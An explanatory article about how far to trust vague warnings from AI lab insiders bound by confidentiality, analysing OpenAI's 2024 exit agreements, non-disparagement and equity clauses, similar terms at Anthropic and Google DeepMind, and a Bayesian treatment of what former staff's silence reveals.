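# Vague warnings from AI lab insiders bound by confidentiality: how far they persuade

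## What may a departing AI researcher say in public, and what not?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly out of public view. Some researchers who leave these companies warn the public about their former employer or about where the technology is heading. Many of them are constrained insiders, meaning current or former AI company employees who are limited by contract or law in what they can say publicly. They often publish vague warnings, which express a judgement or a fear but include no event, date, document or figure that an outsider could check. Anyone deciding how seriously to take such a warning needs to know what the speaker had promised to leave out.

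In May 2024, Jan Leike wrote one of the best-known public statements by a departing AI researcher, a thread on X explaining his resignation from OpenAI. He had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems under human control once they become more capable than people. He resigned a couple of days after the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, announced his own departure. Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered the thread on 17 May in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, a headline based on Leike's statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

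That is a judgement, and readers can't check it because Leike did not name a product, a process that OpenAI skipped or a date on which the priorities changed. OpenAI could reply by pointing to its safety staff, and Leike could reply that nobody listened to them, but an outsider still couldn't tell who was right. Most of the thread is just as hard to check. Leike's remark that building machines smarter than humans is "an inherently dangerous endeavor" concerns the technology, and would be just as true or false if OpenAI did everything right. He also wrote that a long disagreement with the leadership over "core priorities" had reached a "breaking point". The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* reports that he thought OpenAI needed to devote much more bandwidth to preparing and securing the next generations of AI models. That shows which way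 he wanted the company to move, but "much more" is too vague to hold OpenAI to.

One of Leike's remarks comes much closer to something an outsider could test. He wrote that in recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had at times struggled for compute, the processing power needed to train and study AI models. When OpenAI announced the team in summer 2023, it publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had available at the time, according to The Decoder. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the pledge more loosely, as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources.

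OpenAI could have kept its pledge even while Leike's team was struggling for compute. If the company had 100 units of computing power on the day of the pledge and 400 a year later, 20 units would fulfil a promise of a fifth of the starting amount but make up only 5 percent of the later total. Leike gave no figure and, in the passages that the press quoted, did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the pledge. The Decoder drew that conclusion itself, qualifying it with "apparently". Leike's remark is nearly checkable, but it lacks the share of compute his team actually received, which reporters could have asked OpenAI to confirm or deny.

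### Four levels of specificity

Warnings from insiders mix different kinds of statements, often in the same paragraph. These statements fall into four levels: expressions of fear, judgements about the company, checkable claims and documented claims.

A researcher who expresses fear says that something bad may happen, without alleging that a particular company has done anything wrong. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher there, is a clear example. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what comes next, and said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Someone could dispute that reasoning, but it contains no factual claim about Anthropic to confirm or refute.

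A judgement about the company is the speaker's assessment of how the employer behaves or what it cares about. Leike's "shiny products" line is one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, gave another in June 2024, when he said that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing" to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do anything a human can. A speaker who makes a judgement is accusing someone, unlike one who voices a fear. The judgement draws on things the speaker saw but doesn't specify.

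A checkable claim is specific enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. Kokotajlo also made one of these, which was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4, OpenAI's model, in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* identified this as his only specific complaint in the New York Times article that carried his remarks. The wording is hedged, because strictly it only describes what employees believed. But it names a company, a product and a missing step, so Microsoft could deny it, and did. "Recklessly racing" is too vague for a denial to be useful. A reporter following up the Bing claim would also know whom to call and what to ask for.

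A documented claim comes with a record that the audience can read. The best example from these years concerns the exit agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024 that it barred former staff for life from criticising the company and put their shares at risk. Vox published the papers, so readers no longer had to trust Piper or the sources. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that "there was a provision about potential equity cancellation" in the exit documents, but added that OpenAI had never used it.

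Each level describes a statement, not the person making it. In the same interview in which Coxon voiced a fear about the future, he also said that Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest and that he had left two months short of that. Those claims are checkable, and Anthropic could contradict them if they were false. The levels show how much a reader must rely on the speaker's reputation, not whether a claim is true or important. Microsoft denied the checkable claim about Bing, and the best-documented claim of 2024 was about a contract, not a dangerous AI system. A fear that no one can check today may turn out to be right. In these terms, a vague warning expresses only fear or judgement.

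### The restraints, one at a time

Former employees face several legal restraints that forbid different things, though people tend to call them all "NDAs" (non-disclosure agreements). Most of these restraints appear in the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff, a letter followed by a contract called a General Release, which makes those papers a useful example. Other companies use other wording, and OpenAI has since dropped parts of its own.

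The most common of these restraints is the duty of confidentiality, an obligation not to reveal a company's non-public information. Employees usually take it on when they start the job. At OpenAI they signed a Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement when they joined, and paragraph 12 of the General Release confirms that it stays in force. Someone who refused to sign anything on leaving would therefore still have to keep the company's information confidential.

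Paragraph 12 is also very broad. It covers confidential information that relates to OpenAI's business or has commercial value to it, and its examples include not only source code and model designs but also "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". The former employee must keep all this in confidence "at all times", with no end date, unless the chief operating officer consents in writing. Paragraph 13 requires the person to return all of the company's documents and data, so even with permission to speak they would not have those records to support a claim.

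The duty of confidentiality leaves speakers free to discuss public information, because paragraph 12 covers only information "of a confidential or secret nature". They may also draw on their general expertise and voice their own fears about the technology. Judgements about a company are harder to classify. Read literally, a clause covering a company's "practices" and "philosophies" might even catch Leike's line about shiny products, since it was an insider's description of OpenAI's practices. But to sue over such a sentence, a company would have to identify the secret it gave away, and that is harder the more general the sentence is. This gives a cautious speaker one reason to stay general.

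The sanction is simpler for current employees, because the company can dismiss them. In October 2026, three people whom OpenAI had fired told NPR that the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). An outsider can't easily tell which account is right, and they could both be right if speaking out involved confidential material.

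Trade-secret law overlaps with the contractual duty of confidentiality but comes from statute. Under US law a trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A departing researcher who discloses a training method or an unreleased model's design may be sued under this law even if all their contracts with the company are void. The protection lasts as long as the information stays secret and keeps its value. In principle, the law leaves researchers free to disclose much else. A manager's bad behavior in a meeting, for example, is not a trade secret merely because revealing it would embarrass the company. But safety-relevant facts are often tied to technical ones. A description of how a model failed a test may reveal how the test works or what the model can do, and either might be useful to a rival.

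Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (UCLA Law Review) treats corporate secrecy as one of the central obstacles to holding makers of algorithms to account. Many algorithms are proprietary and therefore hard for outsiders to scrutinize, and US courts have refused to let criminal defendants see the source code behind the evidence against them. Katyal gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who in 2018 risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements by describing how Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target voters. Federal inquiries followed. Wylie named the firm, its method and an approximate number of profiles, the kind of detail that confidentiality duties are meant to keep secret.

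Worries about trade secrets also limit people who never worked for the company. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, have sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models can publish. These evaluators are the people best placed to support an insider's account, and they may face similar limits.

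A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids criticising the company. It can apply even to true statements and to facts that anyone can read in a newspaper. In paragraph 14 of the General Release, the employee promises not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Defamation requires a false statement, at least in American law, but a true statement can still be "disparaging" or "derogatory". The promise covers OpenAI's officers, directors, employees and investors as well as the company.

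Paragraph 14 sets no time limit on the ban, and Piper's report for Vox, as quoted by Simon Willison, describes it as lasting for the rest of the signer's life. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* relayed a Washington Post report that Google DeepMind contracts contain a similar non-disparagement term, which continues after people leave. Google has begun removing the term from new contracts but has not changed the old ones, and it told the Post that it does not plan to enforce the term against former employees. One employee said that if the company can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

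The non-disparagement clause allows general warnings about AI, as long as no reader would take them as criticism of the former employer. Paragraph 14 also exempts rights that employees cannot sign away, such as the right to act together over their working conditions, and allows them to obey court orders. It is less certain whether the clause permits sober, factual criticism. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tried to list who was still under these terms. In the comments, one signer recalled assuming that the clause could not cover saying something true and reasonable. The same person had since heard from lawyers that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. That may well be correct, but a signer would have to go before an arbitrator to find out.

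In paragraph 10 of the General Release, the employee also promises to keep the terms of the agreement itself confidential "now and forever". The employee may tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, defined as spouse or domestic partner, parents and children, and is liable if any of them talks. A clause like this stops former employees from explaining their silence, so one who declines to criticise OpenAI looks the same as one who has no criticism to make. It protects no secret about AI. People usually mean this clause and the non-disparagement clause together when they refer to a gag clause.

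Paragraph 10 protects the "terms" of the agreement, so someone might say "I signed a release" without revealing any term. Piper read it more strictly and wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. At least one person bound by the agreement also read it strictly. This person, a commenter on the LessWrong post, had received an email from OpenAI lifting the non-disparagement clause and wanted to tell people, but noticed that the promise not to mention the clause still applied. The commenter asked the human resources department for permission to reveal it, and got it. Paragraph 10 does not bind people who never signed, so they can say that they didn't. As more of them do, everyone else's silence becomes more noticeable.

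Finally, equity terms add a financial penalty for breaking the other promises, though they forbid nothing themselves. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar units, which employees earn over time. Once earned, these units are called vested equity, and people reasonably think of them as their own property. Under OpenAI's letter, leavers had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, and the release itself lapsed if they did not sign it within seven. Under paragraph 11, OpenAI may recover those units and legal fees if it proves a breach, on top of any damages. Piper estimated that the equity at stake was likely worth millions of dollars per person.

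Limits on selling equity can also put quieter pressure on former employees. OpenAI's units did not trade on a stock exchange, and holders could sell only at occasional sales. One former employee in the LessWrong thread, who has since worked with METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could not even donate the units or give them to a colleague. A company that decides who may take part in the next sale can leave a critic with equity that is worth a great deal on paper but that nobody can buy. This pressure lasts as long as the person holds the equity. It does not affect someone who has sold everything, or someone like Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his equity there vested (though he still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer). A person with no equity can still owe money under the damages clause.

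These terms, as OpenAI wrote them, restrict what a person can say to the public, but none of them stops a person from giving information to a state or federal agency. Statutes that protect whistleblowers can also override some contracts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists these protections among the key instruments for transparency.

### One cancelled test, several sentences

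In an invented example, a company plans a ten-day safety test of a new model, but a manager stops it after three days so that the launch can go ahead on time. An employee who saw this happen resigns, signs a release worded like OpenAI's, and wants to tell the public. The table applies that wording literally to things the employee might say, though a court might interpret it more generously.

| What the former employee says | Confidentiality duty | Trade-secret law | Non-disparagement clause | Clause hiding the agreement |
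|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am afraid that companies in a race will skip safety tests." | allows | allows | allows | allows |
| "My old company does not take safety testing seriously." | unclear | allows | forbids | allows |
| "In March the company stopped a ten-day test of its new model after three days." | forbids | probably allows | unclear | allows |
| The same sentence, with the test log attached | forbids | forbids if the log shows valuable methods or results | unclear | allows |
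| "The company's published report describes a three-day test, which is disgracefully short." | allows | allows | forbids | allows |
| "I have more to say, but I signed a non-disparagement clause." | unclear | allows | unclear | forbids |

The table has no column for the equity terms because they add a penalty to the other restrictions. If a departing researcher says something that the confidentiality duty, the non-disparagement clause or the hiding clause forbids, the General Release also lets OpenAI try to take their vested units.

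An expression of fear is the only statement allowed in every case. It is also the one from which the public learns least about this company, since it doesn't reveal that a test was ever planned, and someone who had seen nothing could have written it.

A reporter could use the sentence about the test in March, but the confidentiality duty bars the former employee from disclosing it. The non-disparagement clause applies less clearly. The sentence contains no insult, and a lawyer could argue that a plain statement of fact is not disparaging, although giving it to a newspaper might well look "calculated to harm". Criticizing the published report breaches no confidence, because everyone can read the report. Only the non-disparagement clause stops the former employee from making that criticism, which any outsider is free to make.

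A confidentiality duty mostly stops a former employee from giving details, while a non-disparagement clause mostly stops them from criticising the company. The former employee with the METR connection argued from experience that the non-disclosure agreements already cover criticism based on anything "you observed internally", so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. That seems right for checkable claims, but it is slightly too strong overall, because people like Leike do publish judgements based on what they saw.

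Lifting a non-disparagement clause therefore does not allow a former employee to disclose confidential details. OpenAI lifted the clause for many people in 2024. Piper, commenting under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, was confident that the company had released the great majority of signers, the main exception being agreements in which it had also promised not to disparage the employee, as in Sutskever's case. In some emails, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement. In others, it released the person only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions (the latter concern poaching staff and business contacts). Neither version gave anyone permission to describe an unreleased model or an internal test. In the invented case, the former employee who receives such an email may now call the company careless and attack its published report, but still may not mention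 what happened in March.

Kokotajlo's position in June 2024 was close to this. He had not signed the exit agreement OpenAI offered him, so its non-disparagement clause did not apply to him, and he called the company reckless in the New York Times. His one specific complaint was about a Microsoft product, and he presented it as something some employees believed. In an open letter he helped to organise that week, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind blamed confidentiality agreements for what they could not say. A confidentiality duty without a non-disparagement clause would produce this pattern of free criticism with hardly any detail, but so would having no worse details to give, and we can't tell from the contract which explanation is right.

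## How did OpenAI's exit agreements come to light, and what did they contain?

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose his equity as a result. He wrote online that the equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wanted to be free to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say and media attention scared him a bit. He was still bound by the confidentiality duty he had accepted on joining.

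A few weeks later, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) made the agreements public and used him as its named example of a refusal. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that week. Leike at first said only "I resigned", and outsiders were speculating about forced exits or a secret project. Piper had seen the exit agreement, which banned criticism for life and threatened vested equity, and thought it explained why nobody was talking. Piper noted that non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but that putting equity someone has already earned at risk is not.

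After the article appeared on 17 May, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

OpenAI's report that it had cancelled no equity could be accurate even though Kokotajlo had confirmed publicly that he had to surrender his equity to leave without signing. OpenAI's equity rules gave a leaver sixty days to sign, so the deadline for someone who left in April was 31 May at the earliest. On 17 May, Kokotajlo could therefore expect to lose all his equity even if OpenAI had not yet cancelled any.

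### How a release of claims became a ban on criticism

The threat to equity and the ban on criticism came from two different documents. Employees held their equity as units in a pair of linked holding companies, and OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for one of them. On its standard schedule, a quarter of a grant vested on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly portions over the next three years. Under Section 7.5(c), if people who left did not sign a general release of claims within sixty days, the company would cut their units to zero, and they would have to return any distributions they were no longer entitled to.

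A general release is usually a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far, and employers often ask for one in return for severance pay. A new employee who read section 7.5(c) would have had little reason to worry, because it concerns legal claims and doesn't mention criticism. However, it required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI write the release itself.

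In paragraphs 5 to 7 of the General Release that departing employees received, the employee gives up claims over pay, discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allows. The contract also goes well beyond a release of claims by requiring the employee to keep its terms secret and never disparage OpenAI. The penalty was in the 2023 agreement, so an employee had to read both documents to see that refusing a lifelong ban on criticism could mean losing their equity.

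Under paragraph 1 of the contract, the employee got to keep their vested units in exchange for signing, but received no severance pay or other new money. A contract normally requires each side to give something, so a leaver could argue that OpenAI gave nothing, since the units were already theirs. OpenAI could answer that the units had depended on a release from the start. That is a decent argument for an ordinary waiver of claims, but a much weaker one for a ban on criticism that nobody had mentioned when the employee accepted the equity.

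Under paragraph 20, anyone who wanted to test the argument had to do so in private arbitration in San Francisco, with each side paying half the costs. The arbitrator would also order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, except where the law forbids it, so a former employee who challenged the ban and lost could owe OpenAI's legal fees as well as their own.

People also disagreed about how much the contract prohibited. In paragraph 14, the employee promises not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with staff, founders, suppliers and investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* treated this as a ban on any action that might damage the company's finances, which would be alarming for someone who later worked in AI regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the clause only stops people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. His reading fits the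 wording better, since the clause lists particular relationships rather than the company's value. The post now includes his objection.

### Seven days to sign

OpenAI's letter gave departing employees sixty days to sign the release, but the release could lapse after seven, so someone who relied on the letter could miss the deadline.

On 22 May, Vox published a second article by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. It shows how OpenAI used the shorter deadline. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the employee had to sign the release within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, the representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book."

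In paragraph 7, the employee acknowledges that they have been advised to consult a lawyer, and in paragraph 9 they declare that they are signing voluntarily and without duress. But a week is not long to find an employment lawyer and have them read a contract tied to a separate equity agreement. By comparison, US law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider an individual waiver of age-discrimination claims, which are among the claims this release covers.

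Vox asked four experts in employment and labor law whether OpenAI had followed the rules. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Most former employees gave in and signed, according to Vox. When one refused and hired a lawyer, the company stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales at which holders could turn their units into money. Under the 2023 agreement, nobody could transfer units without the company's consent, and section 7.9 let the company's manager, another OpenAI entity, choose who could take part in each tender offer.

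When Vox asked about this tactic, an OpenAI spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but the spokesperson did not address people who had refused to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning.

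The 2023 agreement also let the company remove a former employee as a member if it decided in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Section 7.5(d) then let it cut that person's units to zero. The company could argue that a damaging critic met this test, though these passages don't mention criticism. Former employees told Piper that they were nervous even after OpenAI began to back down, because the company would still have other ways to reach their equity if it gave up one.

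### What Altman knew

Altman conceded the equity provision in a post on X on 18 May, the day after the first article. He repeated the spokesperson's assurance about vested equity, called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that the team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

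Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a similar account in a message leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the long delay was his fault. Exit papers dated as late as 29 April still contained the old terms. That doesn't disprove Kwon's account, because OpenAI may not have replaced the clause within two weeks of noticing it in mid-April. But it could have stopped sending out the old form in the meantime.

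The executives' signatures on the documents were a bigger problem. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the letter telling departing employees that they needed to sign a release to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the General Release. Altman signed the equity agreement dated 10 April 2023 three times, once for the managing entity and twice on behalf of the members.

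In 2023, thirteen months before Altman said he hadn't known, he signed an equity agreement with a rule that cancelled the equity of anyone who didn't sign a release. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggest he did know, but they show slightly less than that. The rule is on page 51 of a dense contract, and chief executives do sign long documents that they haven't read closely. His signature also doesn't show that he had seen the exit contract, which banned criticism and was signed by Lightcap. And his post was about "exit docs", which the equity agreement is not.

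Still, when Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the equity agreement without Altman's knowledge, the company did not answer directly. Kwon apologised for the distress and promised to do better. If lawyers had drafted the agreement and Altman had signed it without reading it, OpenAI could have said so. Its account is even harder to believe for the leadership as a whole, because Kwon signed a letter that states the condition in one plain sentence.

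OpenAI's strongest point was that it had never carried out its threat to cancel vested equity. Vox published several of the company's warnings about equity but no case in which it had cancelled vested units. Critics reasonably answered that a threat doesn't need to be carried out if nearly everyone gives in. Signers kept the equity they had earned, but that is weak evidence that they felt free to refuse, since they couldn't know that the company wouldn't follow through.

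Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By then the company had decided to go further than Altman's first offer, which relied on worried former employees to come forward.

### Whom OpenAI released

OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on 23 May that the release covered a majority of past employees. In a message to former employees that Bloomberg had seen, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", so the promise also covered Kokotajlo, who had not signed.

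Outsiders could not easily tell how many people had received this message. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed the exit agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. The post raised the concern that OpenAI might have skipped some people, perhaps including those who now evaluated its models or worked on AI policy. Piper was confident that OpenAI had not skipped anyone, largely because of her own contacts. She had been in touch with around half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Nobody had told her otherwise, and she thought a selective release would be hard to keep secret.

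Piper's evidence is better than the count of five. Released people have many reasons not to announce it, including a wish to stay out of a controversy, so we would expect few public reports even if everyone had received the message. Piper, by contrast, already knew her contacts before anyone had news to share. If OpenAI had released only half of its former staff, and her six contacts were a random sample of them, the chance that all six had been released would be one in 64. They weren't a random sample, though, and six people can't rule out that OpenAI left out a handful of prominent safety researchers.

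People who had signed before 2019, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit and staff had no equity to lose, did not reliably receive an email releasing them, although Piper knew of none who had asked the human resources department for a release and failed to get it. Piper also thought the exception for mutual clauses probably covered the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. If so, some of the people best placed to compare the two companies' safety practices were still bound by a promise not to criticise OpenAI.

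It was also unclear how binding the emails were. Under paragraph 19 of the General Release, the parties could amend it only in a writing that both had signed, and an email from the human resources department does not meet that requirement. One recipient, who had since worked with METR, raised this doubt. In practice, OpenAI would have had difficulty suing someone for relying on its own written assurance, and the press coverage would have been very damaging. The emails also did not address tender offers, and Piper called on the company to promise that it would not exclude critics from them. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its policy and would let current and former employees take part in tender offers on the same terms.

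Nobody has established whether Leike had signed when he posted his thread on 17 May. If he had, the line about "shiny products" looks like a breach of paragraph 14, and he was risking his equity. But he had resigned only days earlier, so even the seven-day deadline may not have passed. He may still have been deciding, or he may have refused or negotiated different terms. OpenAI had not yet made any public promise about equity, so he took some financial risk unless he had an undisclosed arrangement.

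### The complaint to the SEC, and other companies' terms

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible violations of securities law to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements broke this rule in several ways. They wrote that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up government rewards for whistleblowing. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make disclosures that the law shields from retaliation, and that it had already dropped the non-disparagement terms.

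The General Release that Vox published supports only part of this complaint. In paragraph 5, the employee keeps the right to file charges with any state or federal agency and to give it information, with no mention of consent. The allegation about rewards has more support. In the same paragraph, the employee waives "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursues a claim on their behalf. The SEC pays successful whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases, and a nervous reader could easily conclude that they had given up that reward. A lawyer might reply that paragraph 20 refers to recovery "from OpenAI", while the SEC pays rewards from its own fund. The complaint also covered other agreements, so the release alone can't show whether the rest of the complaint was right.

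On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman to ask, among other things, whether OpenAI would refuse to enforce its non-disparagement agreements and whether it would honor its promise of computing power for safety research. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received the whistleblowers' letter, wrote separately to ask about the agreements. At the start of August, Altman said publicly that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. He repeated that the company had never used those provisions.

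After a LessWrong user alleged that Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that the company had routinely put such terms into severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them in June because they conflicted with its mission. He said signers were free to reveal that they had signed, but conceded that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

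Refusing to sign had milder consequences at Anthropic than at OpenAI. An employee who turned down a severance agreement at Anthropic lost money the company was offering, while one who refused OpenAI's release stood to lose something they had already earned. The restriction on speech could be much the same. Anthropic dates its own clean-up to June, just after the Vox articles.

OpenAI and Anthropic have said they removed non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements in 2024. As of November 2026, Google DeepMind was dropping them only from new contracts. These are stated general policies, and someone who negotiates an individual settlement may still accept limits on what they can say.

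How much leverage equity gives a company also varies from person to person. Coxon had no vested Anthropic equity to lose, whatever papers the company offered him. But if the 2023 rules or similar ones still apply to the OpenAI equity he mentioned to Mills, OpenAI has a say in when he can sell it.

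## Did the gag clauses count as evidence about safety?

A reader who learned in May 2024 that OpenAI had barred its former staff from criticising it could draw several conclusions. The mildest is that their silence had never been evidence that all was well. A harsher one is that OpenAI's managers are not candid, so the public should discount their assurances on other subjects, including safety. The harshest is that OpenAI had serious safety failings and used the clauses to hide them. The mildest and harshest conclusions need different evidence, though it is easy to slide from one to the other.

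A common reply to all of them is that such clauses are boilerplate, which lawyers copy from one contract to the next. This reply has considerable merit. Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi used two large surveys, one of firms and one of workers, and found that 57 percent of the workers were covered by non-disclosure agreements and 88 percent of the firms used them. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*, most private-sector employers in the United States now use non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements, increasingly to stop people from talking publicly about bad experiences at work. But these figures don't show how many employers ban criticism for life or threaten to take away equity that someone has already earned, which is what made OpenAI's papers unusual. The boilerplate reply is also much stronger against the harshest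 conclusion than against the mildest.

### What the silence was worth

The mildest conclusion is that silence from people bound by gag clauses should reassure us less. The reply that such clauses are common doesn't weaken this conclusion at all, because a clause keeps people quiet whether a lawyer wrote it to hide a scandal or copied it from a template. If the clauses are common, silence at many other companies should reassure us less too.

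Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how strongly the silence should count as evidence. The reader states the belief as odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

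Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.30 that OpenAI has serious safety failings, which gives odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The reader then notices that researchers keep leaving and that none of them criticises the company. If they are free to speak, their silence is reassuring. If they would certainly all stay silent about a company without serious failings, but there is only a one in four chance that they would all stay silent about a company with them, the likelihood ratio is 0.25. The odds then fall to about 0.11 and the probability to about 0.10.

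Now suppose that each of these people could lose a fortune by speaking. Even at a company with serious failings, there might be a 95 percent chance that they would all keep quiet. The ratio is then 0.95 and the probability is about 0.29, so the reader learns almost nothing from the silence.

The reader might also treat the clause itself as evidence. If companies with serious failings are 1.5 times as likely as others to impose one, the reader multiplies the odds by another 1.5 and gets about 0.38.

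| What the reader takes into account | Likelihood ratio | Probability of serious failings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief only | none | 0.30 |
| Former staff are silent and free to speak | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Former staff are silent and gagged | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| The same, with the clause itself as evidence | 0.95 × 1.5 | 0.38 |

A reader who had assumed that former staff were free to speak would move from 0.10 to 0.38 after reading Piper's article. About two thirds of that increase comes from no longer finding the staff's silence reassuring, and the rest comes from treating the clause as evidence. So even a reader who thinks the clause has no bearing on OpenAI's safety should end up near 0.29. This correction applies only to people who had found the silence reassuring. Someone who had never thought about it would have been at 0.30 before reading the article, and counting the clause would raise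 that only to 0.39.

Some field evidence suggests that non-disclosure agreements hold back bad news. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied three US states that stopped employers from using these agreements to conceal unlawful conduct at work. Afterwards, workers wrote more negative reviews of their employers online, average ratings fell by about 5 percent, and work-related complaints to federal agencies rose.

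A 5 percent fall is modest, so a ratio of 0.95 may be too high for an ordinary employer, where some bad news gets out anyway. But OpenAI's former staff had much more to lose than most workers. They also couldn't rely on the anonymity of Glassdoor, the review site in the study, because a detailed complaint about a small research team would soon have revealed its author. Even so, a few of them did speak, including Kokotajlo.

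In the 2026 version of their study, Sockin and colleagues argue that these agreements also hurt good employers, who find it harder to stand out when nobody can complain about the bad ones. The same applies to AI companies. In the example, a company with no serious failings left the reader's probability at 0.29 by gagging people, when it could have brought it down to 0.10 just by letting them speak.

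### Why silence can be news, and how a contract changes that

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers why silence can be informative. In their models, someone has facts they can prove and chooses whether to disclose them. The audience ends up treating silence as the worst possible news, a result economists call unraveling.

Sah and Read illustrate this in *Mind The (Information) Gap* with a student who reports two As and a B but leaves out a fourth grade. The student would have reported an A, so the reader can rule that out. The best remaining possibility is a B, but a student with a B would rather report it than have people suspect something lower. The same reasoning rules out a C and then a D, which leaves an F.

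A former employee who wants to warn the public has the opposite motive from the student, because they gain by revealing bad facts. If they can speak freely and prove what they saw, they will reveal a grave failing, and also a moderate one, so that nobody assumes they saw only something trivial. Silence then means they had nothing to report. Taken literally, the model would put the ratio at zero, compared with 0.25 in the example.

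Sah and Read list the conditions that this result needs. The speaker must have the information, be unable to misrepresent it credibly, and lose nothing by disclosing it. Everyone must agree on what counts as good or bad, know the range of possible values, and know that all these conditions hold. An exit agreement like OpenAI's violates one of these conditions because it makes disclosure very costly.

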